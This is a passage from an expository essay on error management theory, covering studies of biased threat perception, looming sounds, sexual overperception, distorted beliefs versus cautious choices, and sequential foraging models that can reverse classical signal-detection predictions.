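Haselton and Nettle put the theory into mathematical form, with snakes as their first example. Suppose that one in ten snake-like objects is a snake and the rest are sticks, and that, compared with the correct response, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. The rule derived earlier then gives a best likelihood-ratio threshold of (0.9/0.1) × (1/50) = 0.18. An animal should therefore treat an object as a snake even if its appearance is up to about 5.6 times as common among sticks as among snakes.

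Haselton and Nettle describe this as assuming a snake when a stick is over five times more likely, given the evidence. That description understates their result, because the factor of five is only the likelihood ratio and omits that sticks were nine times as common to begin with. Multiplying 5.6 by 9 gives about 50, so at the threshold the object is about 50 times as likely to be a stick as a snake. An animal that follows the rule will jump at things that have only a 2% chance of being snakes.

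They also conclude that whenever one error is more harmful than the other, the best threshold favours the less harmful one. That is too general, because a threat can be rare enough to outweigh the difference in harm, as it can in baggage screening. With these snakes, the threshold favours alarm only when a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

The same formula can justify doubt. Haselton and Nettle suppose that 40% of men would desert a partner, that wrongly doubting a committed man does a woman 5 units of harm, and that wrongly trusting a deserter does her 30. The threshold is (0.4/0.6) × (30/5) = 4. She should believe in a man's commitment only if his behaviour is at least four times as likely from a committed man as from a deserter. At that threshold, she would be about 86% sure that he is committed.

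Error management theory can also favor optimism. When an attempt has little downside and success would bring a large benefit, failing is a less serious error than not trying, so people should overrate their chances. Haselton and Nettle conclude that people should be fearful about harm from outside and optimistic about what they can achieve by their own efforts, a combination they call paranoid optimism. They cite a review of more than 70 life-satisfaction studies from nine countries, in which people tended to believe that their own lives were getting better while life in their country was getting worse. In another study, people thought they were less likely than average to be in a car accident when they were driving, but not when they were passengers.

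Both findings are consistent with error management theory, but neither study varied the consequences of being wrong. People also know their own lives firsthand and their country largely through the news, which could explain the first result without an evolved bias.

### Sounds that approach

Hearing is a useful test because the judgements are simple and have little to do with culture. A listener who expects an approaching object to arrive later than it does may be hit by it, while one who gets ready too early wastes only a moment. In *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds*, Neuhoff (2016) asked 80 people online to listen through headphones to simulated approaching and receding sounds and estimate their speed. Their estimates averaged 39 miles per hour for approaching sounds and 32 for receding ones, and the difference was largest for sounds close to the listener. In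 a second experiment, 200 people each heard sounds moving in only one direction, so that they could not guess the hypothesis by comparing the two. The average estimates were 36 miles per hour for approaching sounds and 28 for receding ones.

The true average speed was about 45 miles per hour, so even the approaching sounds seemed slower than they were. Neuhoff notes that people usually underestimate speeds when they estimate them in numbers, and he relies only on the comparison between the two directions. Experiments on arrival times give more direct evidence of a safety margin. *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds* describes a 1990 experiment by Schiff and Oldak in which people watched a vehicle approach until it disappeared from view, then pressed a button when they thought it would reach them. They pressed too early, by 20% to 40% of the true time. People who only hear an object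 approach also tend to expect it too soon.

Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *No error on the side of safety*, tested whether hearing has a built-in safety margin and did not find one. They played tones that grew louder, as the sound of an approaching object does, or quieter. A quarter of a second later they played another tone and asked whether it matched the loudness at which the first had ended. With such a margin, listeners should remember a rising tone as ending louder, and therefore nearer, than it did. The 30 students in the first experiment did not, and when the tones were loud, which imitates a closer object, they remembered the ending as clearly quieter than it was.

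The second experiment, with 32 students, also measured errors for steady tones. After Merz and colleagues subtracted those errors, rising tones showed almost no shift, but students still remembered fading tones as ending louder than they had. If anything, receding objects seemed too near. Merz and colleagues explain the pattern with a general account of how people perceive speed. They also question an earlier experiment by Neuhoff, in which listeners placed both approaching and receding sounds about 5 metres away when the sounds were really at 20 metres. That experiment had no stationary sounds for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the error was due to movement.

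Both sets of results could be right, because judging how loud a sound was when it stopped is different from judging when its source will arrive. The bias may enter when people extrapolate, rather than when they hear the sound. That would still be error management, but the common description of the bias as a distortion of perception would be wrong.

Differences between listeners provide better evidence that the bias is related to the harm a miss would do. An approaching object is more dangerous to someone who cannot get out of its way or fend it off. Neuhoff reports that the bias is larger in people with less physical strength and poorer cardiac fitness. Women also hear approaching sounds as closer than men do, although the sexes do not differ for sounds that move away. These are correlations, and fit and unfit people differ in other ways too. But strength and fitness are closely related to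 the harm a miss would do, and the researchers measured them separately from the bias.

Other details of the research show how easily one can propose a harm to explain a bias after finding it. In *Adaptive rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) report that the bias appears for tones but not for broadband noise, a hiss of many frequencies. They take this as a sign of good design, because living things produce almost all the tones in nature. Yet their example of a danger this bias protects against is a falling rock, which sounds much more like noise. If the experiments had found the bias for noise and not for tones, the rock would have explained it equally well.

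### Friendliness and sexual interest

Researchers have done far more work on men's overestimates of women's sexual interest. Obrecht and Agrillo (2026), in *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age*, collected 63 publications reporting 83 studies. The participants' average age across the studies was 22.9. Before 2014, every sample had an average age between 18 and 26, and Obrecht and Agrillo found no study that set out to replicate the effect in people over 40. The bias has appeared in the United States, Norway and Japan, but the participants were mostly students.

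Not all studies find that men overestimate women's sexual interest. Men in long-term relationships tend to underestimate their partner's interest. Other researchers found no robust bias once they allowed for people's openness to casual sex or their past success with partners. Obrecht and Agrillo describe a study in which women with an average age of 42 rated other women's interest in a man higher than their own, especially if he was attractive. This supports the suspicion that women's self-ratings are a poor measure of their actual interest, and that comparing men's estimates with self-ratings alone therefore exaggerates men's errors.

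Studying older men would fill a gap in the evidence but might not test the theory. Obrecht and Agrillo explain that the bias might weaken with age because men become less fertile, or persist or even grow because the few remaining opportunities are too valuable to miss. Since the theory allows both results, neither would support it much.

The theory makes a more specific prediction for women, which is that they should become less sceptical about men's commitment after the menopause, because trusting the wrong man can no longer lead to a pregnancy. Obrecht and Agrillo cite a study that found this scepticism in young women but not in postmenopausal women. Experience could also explain the difference, although one might expect experience of desertion to make women more sceptical.

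### A man with a kitchen knife

An angry man can do more harm if he has a knife, so overlooking his anger is a more dangerous mistake, and observers should need less evidence to see it. Moser, Ellk and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier test of this idea with 476 American adults in *Possessing potential weapons (still) heightens anger perception*. Participants saw a photograph of a man who was described as enjoying cooking. He held a kitchen knife in one version, while in the other he was empty-handed and the knife appeared in a separate picture beside him.

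On a scale from 0 to 9, people rated the man's anger at 4.36 when he held the knife and 3.64 when he did not, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought him slightly more prone to anger in general (5.36 against 5.02) and more unpleasant (4.98 against 4.31). Moser and colleagues had registered these three predictions in advance, along with three others that failed. The man did not seem less fearful by temperament, less prone to disgust or more dishonest when he held the knife. The researchers had also predicted that a friend of the armed man would seem angrier and more formidable than a friend of the unarmed one, but the knife did not change any rating of the friend.

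The design is good because the experimenters varied how harmful a miss was likely to be and saw how judgements changed. But the results are less specific than the theory. The largest effect was on unpleasantness, which would also rise if the knife simply made a bad impression. The man's pose also differed, because he held the knife out to his side but let his empty hand hang down. Moser and colleagues reply that in the earlier study, harmless objects held in the same pose, such as a spatula, did not have the same effect.

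The experiment also cannot show that the participants were wrong. If people holding knives are angry slightly more often than people with empty hands, it is partly reasonable to treat the knife as evidence and see more anger in them. To establish a bias, researchers would have to know how angry such people really are.

### How far the theory reaches

Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of error* (2013) that scholars in many fields have discovered the same pattern independently. Their list of 17 works begins with Pascal's Wager and includes research on animal signals, superstition, overconfidence and states' suspicion of each other's intentions. Few of these works cite one another. They add that two errors are almost never equally harmful, so some bias should be normal in nearly every kind of judgement. They suggest that most if not all psychological biases can be recast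 in the theory's terms.

The 17 works mainly share an argument. *The evolution of error* classifies only two of them as including experiments, and the rest as mathematical models or verbal reasoning. Their agreement is good evidence that the logic is sound, which signal detection theory had already established, but much weaker evidence that natural selection produced any particular bias.

Haselton, a co-author, had applied the theory more selectively four years earlier. She and her colleagues divided apparent biases into products of error management, side effects of simple rules that usually work, and artefacts of unnatural laboratory tasks. They attributed hindsight bias, the tendency to misremember one's earlier predictions as closer to what happened, to how memory updates. This narrower version of the theory is easier to test because it allows some biases to have nothing to do with one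 kind of error doing more harm than another.

Unrealistic optimism is a difficult case for the broad version of error management theory. In *Born to be Biased?* (2017), the philosopher Anneli Jefferson accepts that error management explains specific reactions, such as seeing snakes that are not there, but argues that general optimism is different because it does not lead to any particular action. Someone who sees a snake jumps back, so researchers can compare the consequences of a needless jump with those of a bite. Someone who thinks they are less likely than average to be mugged might be avoiding dangerous streets, or might be taking no precautions at all. Unless researchers know which, they cannot tell how much harm the belief does or whether it is the less harmful error.

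When optimism does affect action, it often seems not to do so in the way the theory requires, which is to encourage people to pursue valuable goals when little would be lost by failing. Optimistic people also put years of work and all their savings into businesses that are likely to fail, and the more they invest, the more they lose if they fail. Optimism can also discourage effort. Jefferson cites a study of an influenza outbreak on a university campus in which unrealistically optimistic students were less inclined to take precautions such as washing their hands. In a well-known 1992 study of HIV-positive men, by contrast, optimism about AIDS went with healthier behaviour, though Jefferson has doubts about how the study measured optimism.

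She also reports that people become less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions. They become more optimistic about avoiding a misfortune if they can easily picture a typical victim who is unlike them, such as an overweight smoker having a heart attack. Neither factor has much to do with the costs and benefits of acting, and she found no convincing evidence that those costs and benefits affect optimism.

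Jefferson suggests that a defender might reply that optimism evolved for immediate decisions with obvious stakes and now misfires on distant ones, as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the results of specific actions in the near future, while varying the benefits of success and the harm from failure. But the reply would considerably narrow the theory, because Haselton and Nettle apply it to modern goals such as success in college. Until someone runs such a test, the case for optimism as error management rests on its plausibility.

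### Where the costs come from

Researchers who infer the costs of errors from a bias cannot then use those costs to explain the bias. The published estimates give some cause for concern. Haselton and colleagues list the costs of both errors for 14 biases, but they describe every cost in words, such as "low", "very high" or "variable, potentially low", and none comes from a measurement. For men who overestimate women's interest, Haselton and Buss describe the cost of a false positive as "perhaps some lost time and wasted courtship effort". That cost would be considerably higher if the man ruined his reputation or got into a fight with the woman's relatives.

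Verbal estimates are also easy to revise. People underestimate their own risk of illness, and Haselton and Nettle admit that this at first seems the opposite of what the theory predicts, since ignoring a health risk is the dangerous error. They suggest that people are really overestimating how well their precautions work. That may be true, but the students who were less inclined to wash their hands do not fit this explanation. Haselton and Buss complained that rival explanations based on upbringing and stereotypes were vague enough to fit any result. Critics can make the same complaint about error management theory, because its estimates of costs can be adjusted.

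Defenders have two answers. The first is that researchers have used the theory to predict biases before anyone had looked for them. The original case is women's scepticism about commitment, and Haselton and Nettle list several more. For example, researchers predicted and found that people underestimate how much their partner has forgiven them for an insult or a flirtation, particularly in unhappy relationships, where wrongly assuming forgiveness might do the most damage. These successes support the theory, but they would support it more strongly if researchers had used data to estimate the harm each error does.

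The stronger answer is that we can test the theory without knowing exactly how harmful each error is. We only need to know that one error does more harm in some situations, or to some people, than in others. The bias should then shift further away from that error in those cases. The comparisons between strong and weak listeners, younger and older women, and armed and unarmed men all test the theory this way. Haselton and Nettle describe others. Many animals refuse a food for a long time after a single bout of sickness, but vampire bats, which live entirely on fresh blood, do not learn such aversions. Darkness strengthens people's stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but has little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant.

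Many of these comparisons change the base rate along with the penalty for error. Attacks may be more common in the dark, and fresh blood is rarely poisonous, so the judgements of an unbiased judge who kept track of probabilities would shift in the same direction. The comparison between fit and unfit listeners is less affected by this problem, because objects presumably approach strong and weak people about equally often. An ideal experiment would hold the evidence and base rate fixed, vary only the penalty for each error, and compare people's judgements with the truth.

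Even a successful test of this kind would show only the direction of a bias. As with the body's defences, showing that the bias is the right strength would require knowing how much more harmful one error was than the other, and researchers have no direct way to measure that for the human past.

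## Cautious choices and distorted beliefs

A person who jumps back from a stick may believe that it is a snake, or may think it is almost certainly a stick and jump anyway because jumping is easy and a bite could kill. The first case involves a distorted belief, a probability estimate that departs systematically from what the evidence supports, while the second is only a cautious choice. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argued that error management theorists had not distinguished between the two. An observer who counts needless jumps cannot tell which one produced them.

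### Usually wrong and still choosing well

McKay and Efferson imagine a film star who meets many women in bars. He would regret a missed opportunity so much more than a rejection that an approach is worthwhile whenever the probability of success is above 1%. Suppose he knows that exactly 2% of women would welcome him. He should approach every woman he meets, even though 98% of them will turn him down. All of his errors are unwelcome approaches rather than missed opportunities, even though his beliefs are accurate.

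Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, give an even simpler case. A man can take a bet that pays him $10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise loses him $1. The bet is worth about $99 on average, so he should take it, even though he will lose 99 times in 100. It would be worth taking even if his chance of winning were only about 1 in 10,000, but someone who saw only that he kept betting and losing might think he was far too optimistic.

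Everyday precautions often work the same way. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, point out that people fasten their seat belts without strongly believing that they are about to crash. An alien scientist would be unfair to diagnose them with paranoia because they so often fasten their belts unnecessarily.

### How much belief an action needs

Let z be the cost ratio, meaning the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, where each cost is the difference between the wrong action and the right one in the same situation. A false alarm wastes R and a miss loses H − R more than a hit, so z = (H − R)/R. In terms of z, the earlier rule of responding when p > R/H becomes

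**p > 1/(1 + z).**

When the two errors are equally bad, z is 1 and a response requires a belief of at least 50%. The requirement falls to 33% when z is 2, 20% when z is 4, 5% when z is 19 and 1% when z is 99. McKay and Efferson emphasise that it falls fastest at first. Raising z from 1 to 4 lowers the required belief by 30 percentage points, and no further increase can lower it by more than another 20. So a modest difference in how bad the two errors are can change behaviour a great deal.

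That conclusion depends on people facing probabilities spread widely between 0 and 1. For rare dangers, the far end of the curve matters most. If the probability of some disaster is 0.5%, raising z from 1 to 100 does not change the decision, because the threshold is still just under 1%. Raising z to 200 does change it, because the threshold falls to just under 0.5%.

Real people also choose less exactly than the formula requires. In McKay and Efferson's model, the chance of responding rises gradually as responding becomes more advantageous. At the noise level they use as an illustration, a person responds 90% of the time only once their belief reaches about 1.7 times the formula's threshold. The required belief is then 87% when the errors are equally bad, 29% when z is 5 and 8% when z is 20, so the curve has the same shape.

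Even someone who knew a person's threshold exactly could not work back to a single belief. McKay and Efferson add a third quantity, q, the person's confidence that the situation involves a cost asymmetry at all. If it does not, the two errors are equally bad. Their equations then imply that a person should respond when

p > 1/(2 + q(z − 1)).

Three people could be exactly on the borderline of responding for different reasons. One thinks danger is 20% likely and is sure that a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm. Another also thinks danger is 20% likely, but thinks a miss is equally likely to be seven times as bad or no worse. The third thinks danger is only 10% likely and is sure that a miss would be nine times as bad. We could not tell them apart by their behaviour alone, and infinitely many other combinations of beliefs would produce the same behaviour.

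### When distorted beliefs could evolve

Because Haselton and Nettle did not separate believing something from acting as if it were true, their theory could be about either choices or beliefs. If it is only about choices, McKay and Efferson say, it is persuasive but not new, because it follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The novel claim is that natural selection distorted the beliefs themselves. McKay and Efferson think this could be true, but that it needs an extra premise. Their argument runs as follows:

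1. When one error is worse than the other, an animal often does best to make the less harmful error more often.
2. Natural selection favours beliefs and decision rules that together produce this pattern.
3. An animal with accurate beliefs and a rule that takes costs into account does at least as well as one with distorted beliefs.
4. Distorted beliefs are therefore an advantage only if some constraint rules out accurate ones.

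The argument depends mainly on the third premise. An animal can find the better action from an accurate probability of danger and how bad each error would be, so a distorted belief can at best lead it to the same action. For example, suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An animal that multiplies the odds of danger by 19, and responds whenever danger then seems more likely than not, will respond in the same cases as one that has accurate beliefs and responds whenever the probability of danger is above 5%.

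The two animals behave differently when they use the same belief for a second decision. If the probability of a snake given the evidence is 10%, the distorted animal believes it is 68%. Both animals jump back, which is the right choice. But suppose they must also decide whether to take a long detour, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40%. The accurate animal stays on the path, while the distorted one takes the detour even though 10% is too low to justify it.

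The online essay *Evolved Bayesians will be biased* argues that natural selection acts on what animals do, so it jointly shapes how they estimate and how they decide. Neither process has to be accurate by itself as long as the combination works. This is a good reason not to assume that evolved beliefs are accurate, but it does not show that they overestimate danger, because errors in the two processes could offset each other in many ways.

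McKay and Efferson illustrate the fourth step with approaching sounds. Estimating an object's arrival time correctly and getting ready well before it is better than expecting the object too early. But if for some reason the brain cannot produce a correct estimate, an early one is better than a late one.

They are less sure what the constraint might be. The neural circuitry for accurate inference might require too many resources. Or a general-purpose mind might have to do worse at one task to do better at another. But many evolutionary psychologists think the mind consists of specialised parts, and if those parts work independently, natural selection should be able to improve each one separately.

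### The replies

Error management theorists have replied that evolution need not have produced a particular solution just because it was possible. In *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009), Haselton and Buss argued that a man who overestimates a woman's interest may gain benefits that a merely cautious policy would not provide. The false belief could motivate him to court her, help him overcome his fear of rejection, and sometimes help him win her over even if she was not interested at first.

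McKay and Dennett, in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, were unconvinced by the first two suggestions. A sensible policy for acting on small chances would also motivate courtship, and it is not clear why natural selection would create a fear of rejection and then a false belief to calm it. They found the third suggestion more promising, because other people may respond to confidence itself. If so, the belief changes the outcome, and the third premise no longer holds in its simple form. But this advantage exists only when there is someone to impress, and a person's confidence or fear does not change how dangerous a snake is.

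Johnson (2010) also asked why false beliefs might work better than cautious policies. He argued that belief in supernatural beings who watch and punish could be useful because it makes people overestimate the risk of being caught when they break social rules. McKay and Dennett did not think the evidence was strong. Experiments had found that people behave better after reading religious words, but the words might influence behaviour without any belief that someone is watching.

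A more general answer came in 2013, when one journal issue carried papers from both sides. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguished biases in what an individual believes (cognitive biases) from biases in what it does (outcome biases). They argued that outcome biases are suboptimal but cognitive biases can be optimal. "Bias" here has a narrower meaning than an excess of one kind of error. The film star's many rejections are part of the best available policy, so they are not suboptimal. Marshall and colleagues criticised proposals that explain overconfidence by the benefits of overestimating one's chances in a fight or of deceiving oneself in order to deceive others. They wanted a theory of how the mechanisms behind behaviour evolved and what constraints those mechanisms impose.

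Johnson and colleagues accepted that accurate estimates and cautious policies could in principle manage errors, and listed six limitations that might have led natural selection to distort beliefs instead:

- **Information.** People rarely know the true probabilities and costs, and may not even notice their mistakes.
- **Processing.** Weighing many variables is demanding and introduces errors of its own.
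- **Efficiency.** A distorted belief might need less energy to produce or maintain.
- **Speed.** It might allow a faster response.
- **Evolvability.** Existing mental machinery might have been easier to modify in this way.
- **The adaptive landscape.** Natural selection cannot pass through a stage that makes animals worse off, so it may settle on a distorted belief even if a better arrangement exists.

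These are reasonable explanations for why animals do not calculate expected costs each time they hear a noise. But most of them also explain why an animal might have a fixed low threshold, which requires no calculation either. McKay and Efferson similarly argue that we need not assume a body that coughs readily overestimates the probability of infection. A constraint favours distorted beliefs in particular only if it makes beliefs easier to change than thresholds. McKay and Dennett concluded that researchers could not settle this without comparing the evolutionary costs of actual cognitive mechanisms.

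Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, observe that most models and experiments use environments far simpler than those in which animals evolved, and that much behaviour seems irrational in these simpler environments. Fox (2024) suggests that people inherit an ability to change how much evidence they demand, so that their biases come from their own experience of costly errors as well as from their ancestors'.

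Even if distorted beliefs helped our ancestors, people who hold them today are still mistaken. Boudry and colleagues warn against giving individuals credit for the good design of their evolved faculties. A readiness to see causes everywhere might have been useful on balance, but that does not make it rational to believe black cats bring bad luck.

### Looking for a distorted belief

To find a distorted belief, researchers need a task in which an accurate person and a biased one would behave differently. McKay and Efferson discuss a 2009 experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett in which people searched for fruit and other resources on a computer. Participants predicted whether the next attempt would succeed and earned the same amount for every correct prediction, so neither error was worse than the other. They tended to expect streaks, although the sequences were as random as coin tosses.

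This seems to be a distorted belief, but no strategy for predicting a fair coin does better than any other, so someone who knew that the sequence was random could have predicted streaks and lost nothing. McKay and Efferson suggest telling people that exactly 50 successes and 50 failures will appear in random order. After two successes, the probability of another is 48/98, slightly below a half, so someone with accurate beliefs would predict a failure. Continuing to predict streaks would lose money, so it would be much better evidence of a distorted belief.

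The research on courtship comes closer to measuring beliefs, because it asks people for judgements and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. In a 1982 experiment by Antonia Abbey, hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk, and male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than female observers did. Although the observers had the same evidence, this difference doesn't prove that any of them were biased, because men and women may have learned different things from their earlier lives and so begun with different but equally justified expectations. McKay and Efferson mention this possibility without endorsing it. If it were right, the two groups' judgements should converge as they watched for longer.

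### An experiment with red and blue

Efferson, McKay and Fehr built a model and an experiment that vary present costs separately from an evolved bias. In the model, the world is in one of two states, which can stand for danger and safety. People know the base rate. Each person receives a private signal, updates their belief by Bayes' rule and tends to choose the action with the higher expected payoff. A cost asymmetry changes only the payoffs. A cognitive bias changes how people perceive the signals, so that they see signs of danger too often without knowing it.

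In this model, unequal costs make people act on weaker beliefs, whatever the source of those beliefs. A cognitive bias has a more limited effect, because people keep learning. Suppose they think signals are right 60% of the time. In a safe world, they should see a danger signal 40% of the time. If the bias raises this rate to more than 60%, their belief in danger tends to keep rising toward certainty. If the bias raises the rate only to 50%, their belief tends to rise when it is below 50% and fall when it is above. A weak bias therefore stops people from becoming sure they are safe, but does not convince them they are in danger.

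Efferson and colleagues also simulated people making long sequences of choices in a safe world. When one kind of error was worse than the other, the simulated people often acted as if the world were dangerous, even though they thought danger was unlikely. Their beliefs consistently moved in the wrong direction only when they had a cognitive bias.

The experiment took place at the University of Zurich, with 670 participants in 20 sessions. A typical session had 34 people making guesses and one monitor, who rolled a die out of their sight. A 1 or a 2 made the state red, and any other number made it blue, so red had a base rate of one third. Each participant saw a private signal that matched the true state 60% of the time and then guessed red or blue. Each session had five rounds, which gave 3,365 guesses in all.

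In half of the treatments, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3, whatever the state. In the other half, the stakes doubled to 6 francs when the state was red. Wrongly guessing blue therefore left a participant 12 francs worse off than a correct guess would have, while wrongly guessing red left them 6 francs worse off, so z was 2. Some groups could see earlier participants' guesses, but this had no robust effect on how often people guessed red overall.

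The researchers tried to use wording to activate a hypothesized evolved bias called hyperactive agency detection. According to the hypothesis, overlooking a hidden enemy was so dangerous for our ancestors that people now tend to see intentional beings behind events that no one caused. The neutral instructions told participants that their income would rise or fall. The other version kept this wording for blue, but for red it read "We will reward you" or "We will punish you". The payments were the same. If the wording activated the bias, people should have guessed red more often.

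Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time when the errors were equally costly and 58.8% of the time when one error cost more than the other. The wording had no detectable effect.

A red signal raises the probability of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue signal lowers it to 25%. With equal costs, red is the better guess only when its probability is above 50%, so a participant who judged the probabilities accurately and saw no one else's guesses should always have guessed blue. With z at 2, the threshold falls to 33%, so the same participant should have followed the signal, guessing red about 47% of the time. The change in costs should therefore have raised red guesses by 47 percentage points, and it raised them by 42. Participants guessed red more often than this benchmark under both sets of payoffs, but noisy choices, attitudes to risk and the influence of other people could all have contributed.

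The same calculation shows that the more accurate strategy can earn less when the costs are unequal. Someone who always guesses blue is right 67% of the time but wins nothing on average, while someone who follows the signal is right 60% of the time and gains 0.8 francs a round.

The experiment is strong evidence that people adjust to costs they can see, but weaker evidence against hyperactive agency detection. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have failed to activate the bias, or activated it too weakly to affect choices. Reading a few words about reward and punishment is a milder cue than hearing a noise in a dark forest. The estimates were also imprecise. In groups with equal costs and no view of others' guesses, the 95% interval for the effect of the wording ran from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The researchers did not preregister the study,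 though they note that another recent study also failed to find evidence for the bias.

### Counting caution twice

Even if evolution distorted human beliefs about danger, people who set an alarm today can keep their estimate of a danger's probability separate from the threshold at which they respond. The estimate should be the probability that the evidence supports, and all the caution should go into the threshold. Someone who raises their estimate because a danger is serious, and then also responds at a low threshold for the same reason, has counted the difference in harm between a miss and a false alarm twice.

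The 20-to-1 detector from the beginning, with its 50 dangers in 1,000 situations, has a best threshold of 5%, which corresponds to a z of 19. Suppose a worried analyst multiplies the odds of danger by 19 to be safe, then passes the result to a manager who applies the 5% threshold. The manager will respond whenever the true odds are better than 1 to 361 (19 × 19), so the real threshold has fallen from 5% to less than 0.3%.

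| Where the caution enters | True probability needed | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 34 | 6 | about 700R |
| Threshold only | 5% | 8 | 151 | about 350R |
| Estimate only | 5% | 8 | 151 | about 350R |
| Both | 0.3% | fewer than 1 | 647 | about 700R |

Counting the asymmetry twice prevents nearly all of the eight remaining misses but adds almost 500 false alarms, so the total loss doubles. In this example, that is as bad as ignoring the asymmetry altogether, although the tie is exact only because the rarity of the danger and the harm of a miss happen to cancel.

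The mistake would be hard to detect from the record of alarms. About 93% of them would be false, which is below this detector's ceiling of 95%, so using the detector would still be better than having none. The manager could defend the alarms on that basis without noticing that an honest estimate would halve the loss.

Adding caution to the estimate instead of the threshold gives the same result only if everyone who uses the estimate knows about the adjustment and faces the same losses from each kind of error. For example, the evidence might support a probability of 5%, but the analyst reports 50%. A second manager, whose precautions are worthwhile only above 40%, would then take them without good reason. If the analyst had reported 5%, each manager could have applied their own threshold, but neither can correct the 50% without knowing how much the analyst added.

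## When decisions repeat and when groups decide

The standard rule for setting a threshold assumes, as the cases of the analyst and the manager did, that one person makes a single decision with no effect on later ones, and that the harm from each error is fixed in advance. But an animal that runs from a noise still has to eat later, perhaps with the same predator nearby, and an animal in a herd may set the whole herd running. In models that include these effects, the best threshold can be higher where danger is more common, and the best policy in a large group can be to have no bias toward alarm at all.

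### A forager that has to eat

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, model an animal that needs 10 units of energy reserves to reproduce. At each step it either feeds, for a net gain of one unit, or flees and loses one. It dies if its reserves reach zero or if it feeds while a predator is present. Before each choice it receives a signal of whether a predator is present, with d′ = 2, and it can use a different threshold at each level of reserves. The best thresholds maximize its chance of reaching 10 units.

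This model derives the harm from each error. Suppose a predator is present on 10% of steps and the animal has 5 units. If it feeds safely and moves up to 6, its chance of eventually reproducing is 90.4%. If it flees and drops to 4, the chance is 85.6%. A false alarm lowers its chance of reproducing by 4.9 percentage points, while a miss eliminates the 85.6% chance it would have had by fleeing, a loss about 17.5 times as large. The best likelihood-ratio threshold is 9/17.5, or about 0.51. At that threshold, the animal flees from 91% of predators and 25% of harmless signals.

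This result matches the ordinary smoke detector principle, but the model departs from it when predators become more common. Nesse, like Bateson and colleagues, expected the threshold to fall, because any given noise is then more likely to be a predator. Trimmer and colleagues found that the best threshold rises, so an animal in more dangerous surroundings should need stronger evidence before it flees.

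This is because fleeing only postpones the danger. The animal comes out of hiding with lower reserves and has to feed more times to reach 10, each time with the same chance of meeting a predator. It can easily make up the loss where predators are rare, but where they are common, every needless flight adds more dangerous meals. An animal there is also less likely ever to reproduce, so it has less to lose by being caught. For similar reasons, the model implies that an animal should flee more readily where food is plentiful, although the standard rule implies that it should feed more boldly there.

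### How the costs change with the danger

McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, obtained the same reversal from a simpler model, in which the animal cannot starve and uses one threshold whatever its reserves. Let g be the probability that it ever gets one unit above its present level. On each step it feeds safely with probability s, flees with probability f, and otherwise dies. If it feeds safely, it has gained the unit. If it flees, it is one unit down and has to gain two, which has probability g². So

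g = s + fg²,

which gives

g = (1 − √(1 − 4fs))/(2f).

An animal one unit short of its goal succeeds if it feeds safely, has a chance of g² if it flees, and has no chance if it dies. A false alarm therefore costs 1 − g² and a miss costs g². With b again standing for the base rate, the best likelihood-ratio threshold is

**(1 − b)/b × (1 − g²)/g².**

More predators reduce the first factor, as in the standard rule, but they also reduce g, which increases the second. The table gives the solutions for d′ = 2. Its fourth column shows the false-alarm rate under the standard rule if the costs are calculated with predators present on 10% of steps and then held fixed.

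| Steps with a predator | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate with costs held fixed | Steps spent fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 30% | 16% | 33% |
| 10% | 20 | 27% | 27% | 34% |
| 20% | 6.5 | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 14% | 61% | 41% |

Between the first row and the third, predators become four times as common, which alone would divide the threshold by almost 5. But a miss goes from being 48 times as harmful as a false alarm to 6.5 times as harmful, which multiplies the threshold by more than 7, so overall the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.62. When predators are present on 40% of steps, the best threshold is 1.2, a slight bias against alarm, while the calculation with fixed payoffs gives 0.08, a very strong bias toward it. Biegler and Brandtzæg, in *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, likewise note that the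 best bias can have the opposite sign when payoffs change over time.

An observer who only counted how often the animal fled would not notice the reversal. As predators become more common, the animal spends more of its time fleeing because it meets more of them, even though it reacts to a smaller share of harmless signals. McNamara and Trimmer predict the same pattern for the immune system if nothing else is likely to kill the animal. A more common infection should then provoke more immune responses overall, but the body should require stronger evidence for each one, to avoid wasting trace minerals.

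McNamara and Trimmer call signal detection theory "perfectly sound" for a single decision with fixed payoffs. The mistake is to change the base rate while holding the costs of errors constant, because the base rate partly determines those costs. They credit Getty with making this point in 1995, to little effect. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) leaves repeated outcomes out of its main analysis but reports that its single-decision model can reproduce the findings of models that include them.

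### When the standard prediction returns

The reversal occurs only if fleeing uses up something that the animal must later take risks to replace. If fleeing used up no reserves, the animal would lose only time to a false alarm. If only predators could kill it, it could wait for near-total silence before every meal. If it could also die of disease, waiting would carry a risk, but that risk would be no greater where predators were common. The animal should then flee more readily where there are more predators, as the standard rule implies.

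The reversal also requires the danger to persist. Trimmer and colleagues modelled a world that switches between a safer and a more dangerous state, with a fixed chance of staying in its current state at each step. The reversal holds when that chance is high, but if the danger is likely to pass soon, an animal does better to hide and feed later. This complicates Nesse's suggestion that an animal should become easier to alarm after an attack, because the best response depends on whether the predator was passing through or has settled nearby.

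In these models, the animal also cannot end the danger. It can feed or flee, but it cannot move to a safer valley or drive the predator off, either of which might make an early response much more valuable.

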